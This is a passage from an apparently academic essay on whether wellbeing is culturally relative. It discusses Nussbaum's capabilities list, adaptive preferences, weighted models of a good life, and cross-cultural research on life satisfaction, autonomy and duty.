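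Relativism also has trouble with people who belong to several cultures. A lawyer in Los Angeles may spend her weekdays at a firm that prizes independence and her Sundays at a Korean church whose members think she should live with her parents. The relativist could say that moving out is good for her by one standard and bad by the other, but this doesn't settle whether she should move out. The relativist could also give priority to the culture she identifies with more, but then her identification decides which culture's ideals count.

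Cultures also change, sometimes because reformers persuade people that an accepted practice is harmful. In late nineteenth-century China, many families still bound their daughters' feet and considered bound feet beautiful and necessary for a good marriage. If the culture's approval made foot-binding good for the girls, the campaigners who called it harmful were wrong at first and became right only once they had persuaded people. A relativist can answer that some campaigners appealed to the older Confucian duty not to injure the body one receives from one's parents. But the campaigners' main point was surely that foot-binding crippled the girls, which it would have done even if no Confucian text had opposed it.

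### Learning to live with less

Some people accept bad conditions because they have got used to them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes people's own satisfaction a poor guide to how they are doing. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes one of Sen's examples, a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 45.6 per cent of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Nussbaum adds that the gap may be partly due to widowers feeling unusually discontented after losing the wives who had looked after them.

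Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person forms it by adjusting to poor options. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water and electricity. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they said that they were cleaner now.

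The philosopher Jon Elster compares adaptive preferences to those of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Nussbaum objects that this comparison covers too much, because adjusting to what is possible is often sensible. A short man who gives up his dream of playing professional basketball is probably better off for it. She says we need an account of which goods people are entitled to in order to explain why his case differs from that of the women in Andhra Pradesh.

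Adaptive preferences are limited evidence against relativism, because if we call a preference adaptive only when it leaves someone without a good on our list, we have already assumed that the list is right. Nussbaum has some independent evidence, because the women who had lived both ways were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. A relativist might say that the programme taught them new standards, which they now use to judge their old lives. This is possible, but it's an odd thing to say about clean water, which prevents disease even in people who have never thought about hygiene.

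Another worry is that setting aside people's firm preferences treats them as irrational. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses this objection to the capabilities approach. One answer is to criticise the options instead of the person. A woman with no income who stays with a violent husband may be choosing rationally between two bad lives, and we can call both bad without doubting her judgment.

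### Nussbaum's list of capabilities

Sen had declined to name a definite list of the most important capabilities, the things that people are able to do and be. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, gives ten that she thinks every society should guarantee to everyone, up to some threshold:

1. **Life:** living to a normal age
2. **Bodily health:** having good health, food and shelter
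3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, safe from violence, with choices about sex and having children
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using one's mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression
5. **Emotions:** loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without overwhelming fear
6. **Practical reason:** forming an idea of the good and thinking critically about one's plans
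7. **Affiliation:** living with and caring about others, as their equal in dignity
8. **Other species:** living with concern for animals, plants and nature
9. **Play:** laughing and enjoying leisure
10. **Control over one's environment:** taking part in politics, owning property and working on equal terms with others

Nussbaum expects to revise her list, and she states the items on it in general terms so that each society can work out the details for itself. For example, she thinks Germany and the United States can reasonably set different limits on free speech, given their different histories.

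Nussbaum's list of capabilities is part of a theory of justice. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she avoids giving a complete account of what makes life valuable so that people with different religions and philosophies can all support the list. Even a relativist about wellbeing could accept the list, like Doyal and Gough's basic needs, as a minimum for many kinds of good life.

Critics call the list paternalistic, and Nussbaum admits that it includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. Her main answer is that governments should give people capabilities and let each person decide whether to use them. In an example she takes from Sen, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. Similarly, the Amish believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics, but they support other people's right to vote. Nussbaum allows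 some exceptions. For example, governments may require children to go to school, and they must not humiliate anyone, even someone who agrees to it.

This answers much of the charge, but options can change a way of life even for people who don't use them. Once every daughter-in-law can afford to leave, for example, the elders may have to make requests where they used to give orders. Nussbaum also concedes that her idea of choice emphasizes critical reasoning in a way that doesn't fit many people's lives.

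The other common charge is that the list is Western. Nussbaum replies that people in every culture ask what they are able to do, so the language of capabilities doesn't even appear to favour the West. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism*, she hopes for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religious and secular views support the same political principles. The first reply is weak, because a question that everyone asks can have different answers in different places. The hope of consensus is more promising, but depends on whether people would agree.

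How people come to agree also matters. Gasper quotes Thanh-Dam Truong, who assesses Nussbaum's approach from East Asian and feminist perspectives and warns against "a vertical form of persuasion" that could eliminate cultural diversity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. Nussbaum would recommend the list to every country but impose it on none, and she reserves sanctions and military force for crimes against humanity. She also argues that a moral claim can be justified long before most people accept it, as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's were. An idea's Western origin doesn't make it false, but Truong and Jaggar give good reasons to ask who took part in writing the list.

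### A contented woman who defers to her elders

Suppose Amina is 35 and lives with her husband's parents. They decide where she works, whom she visits and how she spends her wages, and she goes along with it. People in her town admire women who defer to their in-laws like this. When an interviewer asks how satisfied she is with her life, she answers 9 out of 10. The table shows what each theory implies about her case given these facts, and a further fact that would change that conclusion.

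| Theory | Verdict on Amina's life | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | It probably goes well, if her answer reflects how she feels. | She is anxious or bored on most days. |
| Informed desire theory | It goes well if this is the life she would want when fully informed. | If she knew what other lives were like, she would want to live separately. |
| Value fulfilment theory | It goes well if deferring to her elders suits her and she endorses it on reflection. | She keeps resenting their decisions, and this spoils other things she values. |
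| Objective list theory | It depends on how much friendship, knowledge and other goods she has. Her satisfaction doesn't settle this. | She turns out to have close friends and skilled work, or to have neither. |
| Cultural relativism | It goes well in this respect, because her culture prizes deference. | Her culture doesn't prize deference after all. |
| Nussbaum's capabilities approach | It gives no verdict on her life as a whole. Deferring is compatible with justice if she is able to do otherwise. | Her in-laws would beat her or throw her out if she refused. |

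Cultural relativism is the only theory here that could count Amina's deference as good for her whatever she feels, wants or is able to do. The relativist could avoid this by requiring that she also endorse her culture's ideals. If her endorsement would be enough without her culture's approval, the view is subjectivist. If both are needed, a woman who chose the same life in a town that disapproved of it would be worse off, even if the disapproval never reached her, and it is hard to see why.

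We can't answer most of these questions from Amina's 9 out of 10. An interviewer could learn more by asking what happened the last time she disagreed with her in-laws. If she says they talked it over and changed their plans, she has more freedom than her deference suggests. If she says she has never dared to disagree, an objective list theorist who counts autonomy as a good would think her life worse. Nussbaum would want to know what she was afraid of, and a hedonist would ask how often she felt afraid.

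## The middle view: shared components with local weights

Even if a culture's approval can't make a life good by itself, the same balance of goods may not suit everyone. Health, friendship, happiness and meaning might be part of a good life everywhere but matter to different degrees in Lagos and Oslo. The engineer's professor and her neighbour could agree that achievement and family matter, and still disagree about whether she should have stayed near her parents.

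### Four things that could vary

Someone who thinks that wellbeing is partly universal and partly local has to say which part is local. There are four main candidates:

- the means of getting a good: one man finds company in a household of twelve, another in three old friends
- the weights: friendship and achievement benefit everyone, but friendship counts for more in one place than in another
- the ideal levels: the best amount of happiness is 9 out of 10 in one place and 7 in another
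- the list of components: harmony with nature is part of a good life in the Andes but not in Manchester

The middle view is mainly about cultural variation in the weights and ideal levels of shared components. Universalists already accept that the means of achieving those components vary. Someone who thinks the list of components itself varies is a relativist about components, unless some deeper standard explains the variation.

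Lomas calls his own position "universal relativism". He thinks societies meet shared needs through systems such as housing, law and marriage, which take very different forms. In his diagram, five things affect wellbeing in every country: family relationships, finances, work, community and friends, and health. History, norms, climate and other local conditions change how these factors affect wellbeing. Most of this variation is in how societies meet the shared needs, but some is in the weights of the factors, since Lomas thinks a culture's values influence how much money matters to people. His five factors are causes of wellbeing, so his position is compatible with several theories of what wellbeing is.

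The broad model of Krys and colleagues concerns the components themselves and allows for different "ideal mixtures" of them. Both their weights and their ideal levels can vary between individuals in the same society as well as between cultures. The philosopher Besser and the psychologist Oishi likewise write that a good life can have several dimensions and vary from person to person. They note that this approach is common in psychology but less so in philosophy.

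The philosopher Anna Alexandrova allows even the list to vary, though not mainly because of culture. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), she defends contextualism, the view that the word "wellbeing" means different things in different contexts. A paramedic who asks a cyclist how she is after a fall is asking about her injuries, while an old friend who asks the same thing over dinner is asking about her marriage and her work. Alexandrova therefore thinks scientists need separate theories for particular groups, such as children or people who care for sick relatives. On this view, paramedics in Lagos and Oslo might share a standard that differs from the one the cyclist's friend uses.

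### Adding up a life

The simplest way to combine components is to multiply each score by its weight and add the results:

W = sum of (weight × score)

Suppose a surfing instructor moves to a new beach every year. Her life (A) scores 8 out of 10 for happiness, 5 for relationships and 5 for meaning. A village teacher is often tired but has a close family, and his life (B) scores 5, 8 and 6 respectively. The table shows how their totals depend on the weights, which add up to 1.

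| Weights for happiness, relationships and meaning | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| One third each | 6.0 | 6.3 |

With the first set of weights, the total for A, the instructor's life, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.8. A is better by these weights and the teacher's life is better by the other two sets, although nobody disagrees about the components or the scores. A has the higher total only if the weight on happiness exceeds the weight on relationships by more than a third of the weight on meaning.

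Equal weights are no more neutral than any other weights. According to Harvard Chan School's *Measuring a life well lived*, VanderWeele wanted to measure the aspects of flourishing together "without necessarily prioritizing any aspect over another". But researchers who then average the scores treat a point of happiness as worth exactly as much as a point of health.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Suppose life C scores 4 on all three components. Its total is 4 whatever the weights, while A and B always total at least 5. More generally, a life that scores lower than another on every component has a lower total under any positive weights, because every term in the sum is smaller. People with very different priorities can therefore agree that some lives are worse than others.

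The formula changes if a component has an ideal level. Suppose the ideal level of happiness is 6 and anything above it adds nothing. The instructor's 8 then counts as 6. With the first set of weights, her total falls from 6.8 to 5.6, just below the teacher's 5.8, even though the weight on happiness is still 0.6.

If too much happiness makes a life worse, we also lose the guarantee that a life that scores lower on every component is worse overall. If each point above 6 cancels out a point below it, an 8 counts as 4, and the instructor's total is now 4.4. A life with scores of 6, 4 and 4 gets 5.2, although it has less happiness, weaker relationships and less meaning than hers. So people who disagree about ideal levels may agree on much less than people who disagree only about weights.

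The formula also lets a high score on one component make up for a very low score on another. A cheerful, driven inventor who has nobody in his life might score 10, 1 and 10. With the first set of weights his total is 8.2, higher than either A or B. Anyone who finds this hard to accept can add a floor, for example a rule that a life with any score below 3 ranks below every life with no score that low. Two cultures could share this floor and still weigh the components differently above it.

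### Inferring weights from life satisfaction

Researchers have three main ways to find out what weights people use. The first is regression. They ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall and with particular parts of them, then calculate how strongly satisfaction with each part predicts overall satisfaction. If satisfaction with money is a stronger predictor in Nigeria than in Norway, they infer that money has a larger weight in Nigeria.

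Oishi, Diener and colleagues used this method in *Cross-Cultural Variations in Predictors of Life Satisfaction* (1999) to test two explanations of why weights might vary. One came from Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which implies that love and esteem count for more once people have food and safety. The other was that people give more weight to whatever they value. In an earlier study, the same researchers had found that satisfaction with grades strongly predicted life satisfaction among people who valued achievement, while satisfaction with friends did so among those who valued benevolence.

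Their first study used answers from 54,446 adults in 39 nations, collected between 1990 and 1993. On average, people who were one point more satisfied with their home life, on a ten-point scale, were 0.50 points more satisfied with life as a whole. The figure was 0.35 for both finances and work. Finances predicted life satisfaction more strongly in poorer nations, and home life predicted it more strongly in richer ones, as Maslow's theory implies. Work predicted it about equally in both. A nation's individualism made no detectable difference to how strongly any of the three predicted life satisfaction.

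The second study covered 6,782 students in 39 countries, and the result for finances did not recur. Oishi and colleagues suggest this is because students usually have enough food and adequate housing even in poor countries. This time the students also rated their satisfaction with themselves and with their freedom, each on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many points higher they scored on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which goes up to 35, for each extra point on either rating.

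| Country | Individualism rating (1–10) | Satisfaction with oneself | Satisfaction with freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.55 | 3.02 | 1.31 |
| Denmark | 7.70 | 1.99 | 1.78 |
| Japan | 4.30 | 2.63 | 1.80 |
| India | 4.00 | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| South Korea | 2.40 | 2.39 | 1.35 |
| China | 2.00 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

Overall, both kinds of satisfaction predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualist countries. Oishi and colleagues conclude that weights depend on values as well as needs. But the evidence for the role of values is weak, because individualist countries also tend to be richer. When the researchers controlled for income, individualism had a barely significant effect on the weight of satisfaction with oneself and no clear effect on the weight of freedom. Japan and South Korea, which were fairly rich but rated as collectivist, look more like Denmark than like China.

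### Asking people what matters

A more direct method is to have people rate how important things are to them. *People almost universally value having good character, happiness, health, meaning, and relationships* (Lomas, Felton and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from 0 to 10 by 131,487 people in 22 countries.

| What people rated | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Being a good person | 8.9 |
| Being healthy | 8.8 |
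| Having good relationships | 8.7 |
| Being happy | 8.5 |
| Having a meaningful life | 8.5 |
| Having plenty of money to do what you want | 8.0 |
| Having a religious or spiritual life | 7.0 |

Priorities varied between countries. Health came first in seven countries, including China, Germany and Japan. Religion or spirituality came last on average but first in Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, so its weight may vary more between cultures than that of most other components.

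These averages are close together partly because respondents didn't have to choose between the items and could give everything a 9. If we divide each average by their total to get weights, being a good person gets 15 per cent and religion gets 12 per cent, while equal weights would be about 14 per cent each. These weights don't show that people would give up almost as much for religion as for good character. "Important" is also ambiguous, since a man may think that being a good person matters most because of what it does for others, even if it makes his own life harder.

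Psychologists Michael Mask, Steven Heine and their colleagues studied what gives people a sense of purpose, according to a report quoted in New Savanna's *Sources of meaning in life are similar across Japan, India, Poland* (2025). They asked more than 1,000 people in Japan, India, Poland and the United States how far each of 16 purposes guided their behaviour. Happiness, self-sufficiency and family were among the top five in every country, and religion and recognition were among the bottom five. The purposes associated with a happy, meaningful or interesting life were also much the same across countries. Heine, a cultural psychologist used to finding more variation between cultures, was surprised by how much the countries agreed.

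People give similar answers when they use their own words. When Pew Research Center (2021) asked what makes life meaningful, family was the most common answer in most of the places surveyed, and work was usually among the top three. These findings do not show that the three African countries are unusual in valuing religion so highly, since Mask and Heine's study included no African country.

*Introduction to a Culturally Sensitive Measure of Well-Being* (Krys, Haas and colleagues, 2022) uses ratings of a perfect person's happiness as weights in a formula like the one above. The researchers combined four scores for each of 12,888 people in 49 countries: their own life satisfaction, their family's life satisfaction, their own interdependent happiness and their family's interdependent happiness. They weighted each score by how highly people in the person's country idealized it. In Japan, personal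 life satisfaction had the lowest weight, 22.5 per cent, and the family's interdependent happiness had the highest, 27.1 per cent.

The weights hardly differ from 25 per cent in any country, and the method makes this almost inevitable. If people in a country give the four kinds of happiness average ideals of 6, 6.5, 6.5 and 7, the weights range only from 23 to 27 per cent. The ratings also measure how satisfied people think a perfect person would be, not how much satisfaction they would give up for more harmony. The method uses the ideal level of something to calculate its weight, but the two can differ. A cook may want only a little salt in her soup and still care a great deal about having it.

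Thirty-six countries moved fewer than three places from their ranking on personal life satisfaction alone, but Malaysia moved 19 and Norway 15. Krys and colleagues attribute these shifts partly to the weights. But Norway's weight on personal life satisfaction was only 0.6 percentage points below an equal weight of 25 per cent. That difference could change its score by about a hundredth of a point, so nearly all of its movement must come from adding the other three measures.

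Countries with high life satisfaction also tended to have high interdependent happiness, with a correlation of 0.88. When components are this closely correlated, the choice of weights has little effect on most comparisons. The psychologist Sonja Lyubomirsky says of happiness and other components of wellbeing, "They almost always go together" (Bradford, 2025, *The problem with 'happiness'*). But weights matter most when people have to give up one component for another, as when the engineer had to choose between a better job and living near her parents.

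### Making people choose

The third method is to make people trade one good for another. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics. They then showed about 4,600 Americans pairs of imaginary options. One option might offer somewhat better health and the other much more freedom. The options in each pair differed on two to six randomly chosen aspects, and people said which they preferred and how strongly. From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave each aspect.

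The wellbeing of "you and your family" had the largest weight, followed by the happiness of the family, health, and being a good, moral person. Life satisfaction came eleventh out of 108 aspects. How happy people feel came 39th, and not feeling anxious came 92nd, although British statisticians ask about anxiety in one of their four main questions. High social status, power over others and a higher income than other people had weights near or below zero.

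Benjamin and colleagues doubt that Americans care so little about status, because other research suggests that people care about it a lot. They think respondents may have described the preferences they would like to have. This may be an advantage if people's considered preferences are a better guide to their wellbeing than their impulses. Respondents also gave more weight to political rights and to compassion for the poor when they voted on policies for the whole country than when they chose for themselves. Anyone who uses such weights has to decide which kind of choice should count.

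Benjamin and colleagues studied only the United States and pooled everyone's answers, so their results can't show whether weights differ between countries. In *A psychologically rich life* (2022), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate asked people in several countries whether they would choose a happy life, a meaningful life or a "psychologically rich" one, full of varied experiences that change how they see things. Some chose the psychologically rich life, so happiness and meaning may not be the only components that need weights. But choosing once among three whole lives reveals less about weights than choosing repeatedly between lives that differ less.

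### Why the methods disagree

The three methods can give different weights for the same person. In Norway, for example, almost everybody is safe, so differences in safety can't explain much of the variation in life satisfaction, and a regression will give safety a small weight. Norwegians asked to rate safety would probably call it very important. If asked to choose, they might trade a little safety for an interesting job but refuse to move to a war zone.

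A regression can also pick up influences that people don't notice or won't admit. A lawyer may sincerely rate money as unimportant and then feel miserable when a colleague gets a bigger bonus. The regression is a better guide to what affects her satisfaction, but her rating may be a better guide to what she values. Which matters depends on the theory of wellbeing.

The weights in a regression also depend on what else is in the equation. Replication Index's *Beyond Hedonism* (2022) analyzes data from more than 9,000 students in 48 nations to find parts of life that predict life satisfaction after controlling for happy and unhappy feelings. Friends may get a small weight because much of their benefit comes from making people cheerful, which the equation counts separately. If researchers leave the feelings out, the weight on friends should rise. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing one country's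 figure from the first equation with another country's from the second would show a cultural difference that doesn't exist.

Choices have the opposite problem, because respondents may not be able to separate the aspects. Benjamin and colleagues told people to assume that anything not mentioned was the same in both options. But it's hard to imagine much better relationships with no increase in happiness, so some of the measured weight on relationships may reflect how much people value happiness.

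### One standard can produce different weights

Weights can differ between people even when exactly the same standard applies to them. Benjamin and colleagues define a weight as the benefit of a small improvement. This benefit usually depends on how much of the good someone already has, as when a second coat helps a person less than the first.

Suppose everyone's wellbeing is the square root of their money plus the square root of their time with friends, each measured in suitable units. Rosa has 1 unit of money and 9 of time with friends, while Lars has 9 of money and 1 of time with friends. One more unit of money adds 0.41 to Rosa's wellbeing (√2 − √1) but only 0.16 to Lars's (√10 − √9). One more unit of time with friends adds 0.16 to Rosa's and 0.41 to Lars's. An extra unit of money therefore adds about two and a half times as much as an extra unit of time with friends for Rosa, and the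 reverse is true for Lars. A researcher might attribute this difference to culture, even though the same formula applies to both of them.

This could explain why, in Oishi and colleagues' first study, finances predicted life satisfaction more strongly in poorer nations. It also means that weights estimated from small changes, such as a 5 per cent pay rise, may be badly wrong for large ones, such as losing one's home.

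Local weights of this kind are a form of parametric universalism. To show that standards differ, researchers would have to compare people with similar amounts of money, friends, health and so on, and find that their weights still differ. Oishi and colleagues took a first step by controlling for national income, and most of the effect of individualism became uncertain.

If some differences remained, we would still have to decide whose weights to use. Suppose a daughter cares more about her work than her neighbours do, in a town where most people put family first. If the town's weights determine how well her life goes, the middle view has the same trouble with dissenters as cultural relativism. If her own weights determine it, then weights are personal, and the town's average is only a first guess at hers. That guess is better when weights differ more between cultures than between people within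 them.

### Could any difference be called a weight?

The middle view risks being able to explain any result. Being single has higher social costs where marriage is the norm, so marriage might matter more there. But Lomas also cites the view that marriage helps people more in individualist countries, because people there get less support from others. Both explanations could be right, but someone who chose between them after seeing the results could explain a larger effect in Sweden as easily as one in India.

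A weight of zero creates a similar problem. If people in some society gain nothing from friendship, a defender of the middle view could say friendship is still on the shared list but has no weight there. This is relativism about components in different words. The claim that cultures share components means something only if the weights are above zero everywhere, and preferably well above it.

With that restriction, evidence could count against the middle view. Researchers could describe two lives that differ only in that one has much better friendships, and ask people in many countries which they would choose for themselves. If most people in some country didn't care, even after experiencing both kinds of life and thinking it over, friendship would probably have no weight there. Researchers could also describe a life like C, which is worse than A on every component. If people reliably preferred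 C, either the list would be missing something or they would think that more of a component isn't always better.

Existing data contain a few possible exceptions, though none is convincing. In Oishi and colleagues' second study, students in Tanzania who were more satisfied with themselves, their food or their freedom were no more satisfied with their lives. The same was true of students in Argentina for finances, food and freedom. But the samples had only 96 Tanzanian and 90 Argentine students, so a real link could easily have gone undetected. Even if satisfaction with freedom had no link to life satisfaction, that wouldn't prove that freedom has no weight in a good life.

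The middle view is also easier to test if its defenders commit to weights in advance. They could estimate weights from one group's choices and use them to predict which of two job offers another group from the same country would take, or regret taking. If local weights predicted no better than weights averaged across all countries, there would be little reason to use local ones.

### Who wrote the list?

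Researchers must choose the components before they can ask how people weight them, and most of these researchers work in Western universities. Mask and Heine drew their 16 purposes from what 200 Americans wrote about what gave them a sense of purpose. People in Japan, India and Poland then rated those categories. People in the four countries may well agree about them, but the researchers could not have discovered a purpose that matters in India if none of the Americans mentioned it.

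The same is true of the seven items in Lomas and colleagues' survey. Respondents could give religion a 2 or a 10, but they could not add harmony, honour or a healthy river. Researchers in VanderWeele's programme at Harvard use five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, and close relationships. They describe each as "almost universally desired" and as an end in itself, but accept that the list is incomplete. So agreement about the items on a list is evidence that those items are shared, but not that the list is complete.

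Open questions are a partial remedy. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* asked 2,799 adults in 12 countries, "What is happiness for you?" The most common psychological answer was inner harmony, which included peace, balance and acceptance. Researchers had usually associated harmony with East Asia, but this sample included no East Asian countries, and an earlier study had found the same thing in seven Western ones. The standard lists had therefore left out something that matters to many Westerners too, which shows that a list can be wrong because of how researchers think and not only because of where they come from.

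Lists do change in response to such findings. The OECD has begun to collect questions about balance and harmony, feeling connected to future generations, and emotional ties to nature, but it has too little evidence to recommend a single question on any of them. Krys and his colleagues have asked people in the United Kingdom to describe a good life. According to Bradford, happiness was the strongest component, but meaning, harmony and love were also common, and the team expects to find more components in more diverse samples.

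How many components cultures share also depends on how broadly we describe them. Psychologists have proposed nearly two hundred, many of which overlap. "Good relationships" is on almost everybody's list, but "obeying one's father" and "keeping in touch with friends from university" are not. A universalist can always get agreement by making the description vaguer, but a vague component gives little guidance. Knowing that good relationships matter doesn't settle whether the engineer should stay or go.

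The hardest cases are goods that don't fit any heading on the usual lists. Lomas describes a study of the Matsigenka, a people of the Peruvian Amazon, who see wellbeing less as individual health than as a balance between the community and its physical and spiritual surroundings. He suggests that a Matsigenka man might not be able to see himself as flourishing while his community was in trouble. A universalist could classify this kind of wellbeing under relationships, but that would leave out the community's balance with the forest and the spirits.

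Alternatively, the universalist could add balance with one's surroundings to the list for everyone. We would then have to ask whether a Londoner's life also goes worse when the community and land around her are in decline, even if her own health, friendships and mood are unaffected. If it does, the Matsigenka have noticed a component that most Western researchers missed. If it doesn't, and no difference in circumstances explains why, then the list varies between cultures, so shared components with local weights are not enough to describe what makes lives go well.

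## Whether autonomy matters where it is not prized

The claim that the components of wellbeing are the same in every culture fails if one of them doesn't matter somewhere. Critics most often say this about autonomy, which Deci and Ryan count among every human being's psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness. Some cultural psychologists think autonomy is a Western preoccupation that matters little to people in the East, as Tang, Wang and Guerrien (2021) explain in *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being*. The dispute is a sharp test of universalism because the two sides make different predictions about people who grow up where others admire loyalty and obedience more than making up one's own mind.

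### Three meanings of autonomy

People use the word "autonomy" for acting willingly, acting independently, and having many options. Priya's parents chose accountancy for her, and she is glad they did, so she acts willingly but not independently. Her cousin Dev defied his father to study film. He no longer enjoys it but stays because dropping out would prove his father right, so he acts independently but not very willingly. Either of them could have had few or many careers to choose from.

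| Meaning | Someone has it when | Someone lacks it when |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | she endorses what she is doing | she acts only because of threats, pressure or guilt |
| Independence | she decides for herself, without following other people's wishes | she follows her family's or her group's wishes |
| Options | she has many alternatives | she has few or none |

Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean willingness, which their critics often confuse with independence. In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar (2001) describe a person who acts volitionally as someone "unencumbered by the dictates and wishes of others". By that definition, Priya does not act volitionally, however happy she is with her parents' choice. Hernandez and Iyengar propose that people in interdependent cultures are instead "collective agents", who are most motivated when an action comes from their group.

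One of Hernandez and Iyengar's own examples suggests that collective agents can act willingly too. Japanese parents try to teach their children to be *sunao*, which roughly means cooperating without feeling that they are giving themselves up. Hernandez and Iyengar explain that such cooperation is a way of expressing the self. Deci and Ryan would call a child who cooperates in this spirit autonomous.

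Other critics focus mainly on the number of options. Markus and Schwartz (2010), in *Does Choice Mean Freedom And Well-Being?*, argue that choice as educated, affluent Westerners understand it is not a universal aspiration, and that too much of it can harm people. Universalists can accept both claims. *To increase engagement, offer less* suggests that even children engage more with something they have picked from a smaller selection. But going from forty kinds of jam to eighty is very different from going from one possible husband to two, so we can infer little about the harm of having no choice from the harm of having too many options.

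International surveys don't always separate these meanings. The World Happiness Report's model measures freedom by whether people say they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Priya might say yes because she likes her life, and a neighbour because she could leave hers. So the link between these answers and countries' ladder scores doesn't show which kind of autonomy matters.

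### When mothers choose

The critics' best-known evidence comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*. In their first study, roughly a hundred children in San Francisco, aged seven to nine, worked on word puzzles. About half were European American and the rest Asian American. Some children chose which of six kinds of puzzle to do. The experimenter told others that she had chosen for them, and told the rest that their mothers had. Both of these groups actually got the puzzles that earlier children had picked for themselves, so the three groups differed in who they thought had chosen but not in what they worked on.

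Iyengar later described the results in her book *The Art of Choosing* (2010). The table shows her comparisons on a scale where 100 is the number of puzzles solved by the children in each group who chose for themselves.

| Who the children thought had chosen | European American | Asian American |
|---|---|---|
| The child | 100 | 100 |
| The child's mother | 40 | 130 |
| The experimenter | 25 | 65 |

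The European American children did far less when anyone else chose, even their mothers, while the Asian American children did most when they thought their mothers had chosen. Iyengar and Lepper found a similar pattern in how long the children kept going with the puzzles in a free period afterwards, when nobody had asked them to work.

These results are strong evidence against a universal need for independence. But it mattered to the Asian American children who chose for them. They solved about a third fewer puzzles when the experimenter chose than when they chose for themselves. Iyengar recalls that one girl asked the experimenter to tell her mother that she had done the puzzle just as her mother wanted, which makes it hard to describe the girl as working unwillingly.

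The second study found a similar difference when the choices hardly mattered. Fifth-graders played a computer game that taught mathematics. Some chose details such as the icon for their game piece, while others had these details assigned. European American children who made their own choices took on harder problems and said they liked mathematics more. Choosing had less effect on Asian American children, who were most motivated when they thought their classmates had chosen.

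Tripathi (2018) ran a more recent experiment with professionals in the United States and India. Participants could volunteer for an online task judging the quality of environmental posters, and the experiment measured their motivation by how much work they did and how long they spent on it. Instructions that emphasized their autonomy led Americans to do more work and Indians to do less. The difference was very large, and it doesn't depend on how people use rating scales, since the experiment measured behavior.

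A universalist might answer that the same instructions meant different things in the two countries. An Indian employee whose manager says "it's entirely up to you" may conclude that the task doesn't matter, and so feel less willing to do it. This explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence that Indians did feel less willing.

All these experiments measured motivation, and a child who solves more puzzles is not necessarily better off, even in the short term. The experiments show that independence motivates some people more than others, but this alone does not establish how it affects their wellbeing.

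### Duty in India and the United States

Research on duty bears more directly on wellbeing. When Buchtel (2011) taught in a high school in Hunan, China, she often thanked her students for their help. They would reply, "Oh, it's just my duty", and she felt insulted, since to her this meant they had helped because they had to. But they said it with the smile she would have expected with "My pleasure!"

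Miller, Das and Chakravarthy (2011), in *Culture and the Role of Choice in Agency*, asked people in the United States and India to imagine helping a relative or friend. Other people strongly expected the help in some stories but not in others. Participants rated how much choice the helper would feel and how satisfying the help would be. Americans thought strong expectations would leave the helper with less choice and less satisfaction, while Indians thought they would make little difference to either. Among Indians, a stronger sense of duty also went with more satisfaction.

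*A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a later overview of this research programme, reports the same pattern. Americans find it more satisfying to act autonomously than to fulfil expectations, while Indians find both highly satisfying. This is evidence that Americans see a conflict between duty and choice where Indians often see none, not that Indians gain nothing from acting on their own initiative.

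*What counts as a choice?* (2010) found that Americans were more likely than Indians to describe actions as choices. Indians were more likely to do so when the action involved responding to another person than when it did not. An Indian student may hardly think of picking a pen for herself as a choice, but may see helping her brother with his homework as one. The paper goes beyond its evidence when it suggests that the benefits of having as much personal choice as possible may be limited to North America, since how people describe an action doesn't tell us how much good it does them.

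Indians also seem to base their choices less on their own preferences than North Americans do, according to six studies of middle-class Indians and North Americans in *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008). This matters for economists, who often infer what is good for people from what they choose. If a woman in Delhi orders what she thinks her guests will like, her order is weak evidence of her own tastes, though she may order it quite willingly.

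The findings from Buchtel's students and the people Miller and colleagues studied therefore count against the view that expectations always reduce autonomy. They count less against Deci and Ryan's theory, which allows people to make a duty their own. But if researchers treat agreement with "I helped because I ought to" as a sign of pressure, they will wrongly classify a student in Hunan who helped cheerfully as having been forced.

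### Following customs willingly

Universalists have tried to measure willingness separately from independence. In *Differentiating Autonomy from Individualism and Independence* (2003), Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States about various cultural practices. Some practices were individualist and some collectivist. Some treated people as equals, and others involved hierarchy or competition. Participants rated possible reasons for following each one:

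- pressure (P): someone insists on it, or would reward or punish them
- guilt (G): they would feel ashamed or guilty if they didn't
- importance (I): they think it is worth doing
- fit (F): they have thought about it, and it fits their other values

Researchers in this tradition often combine such ratings into a single score:

willingness = 2F + I − G − 2P

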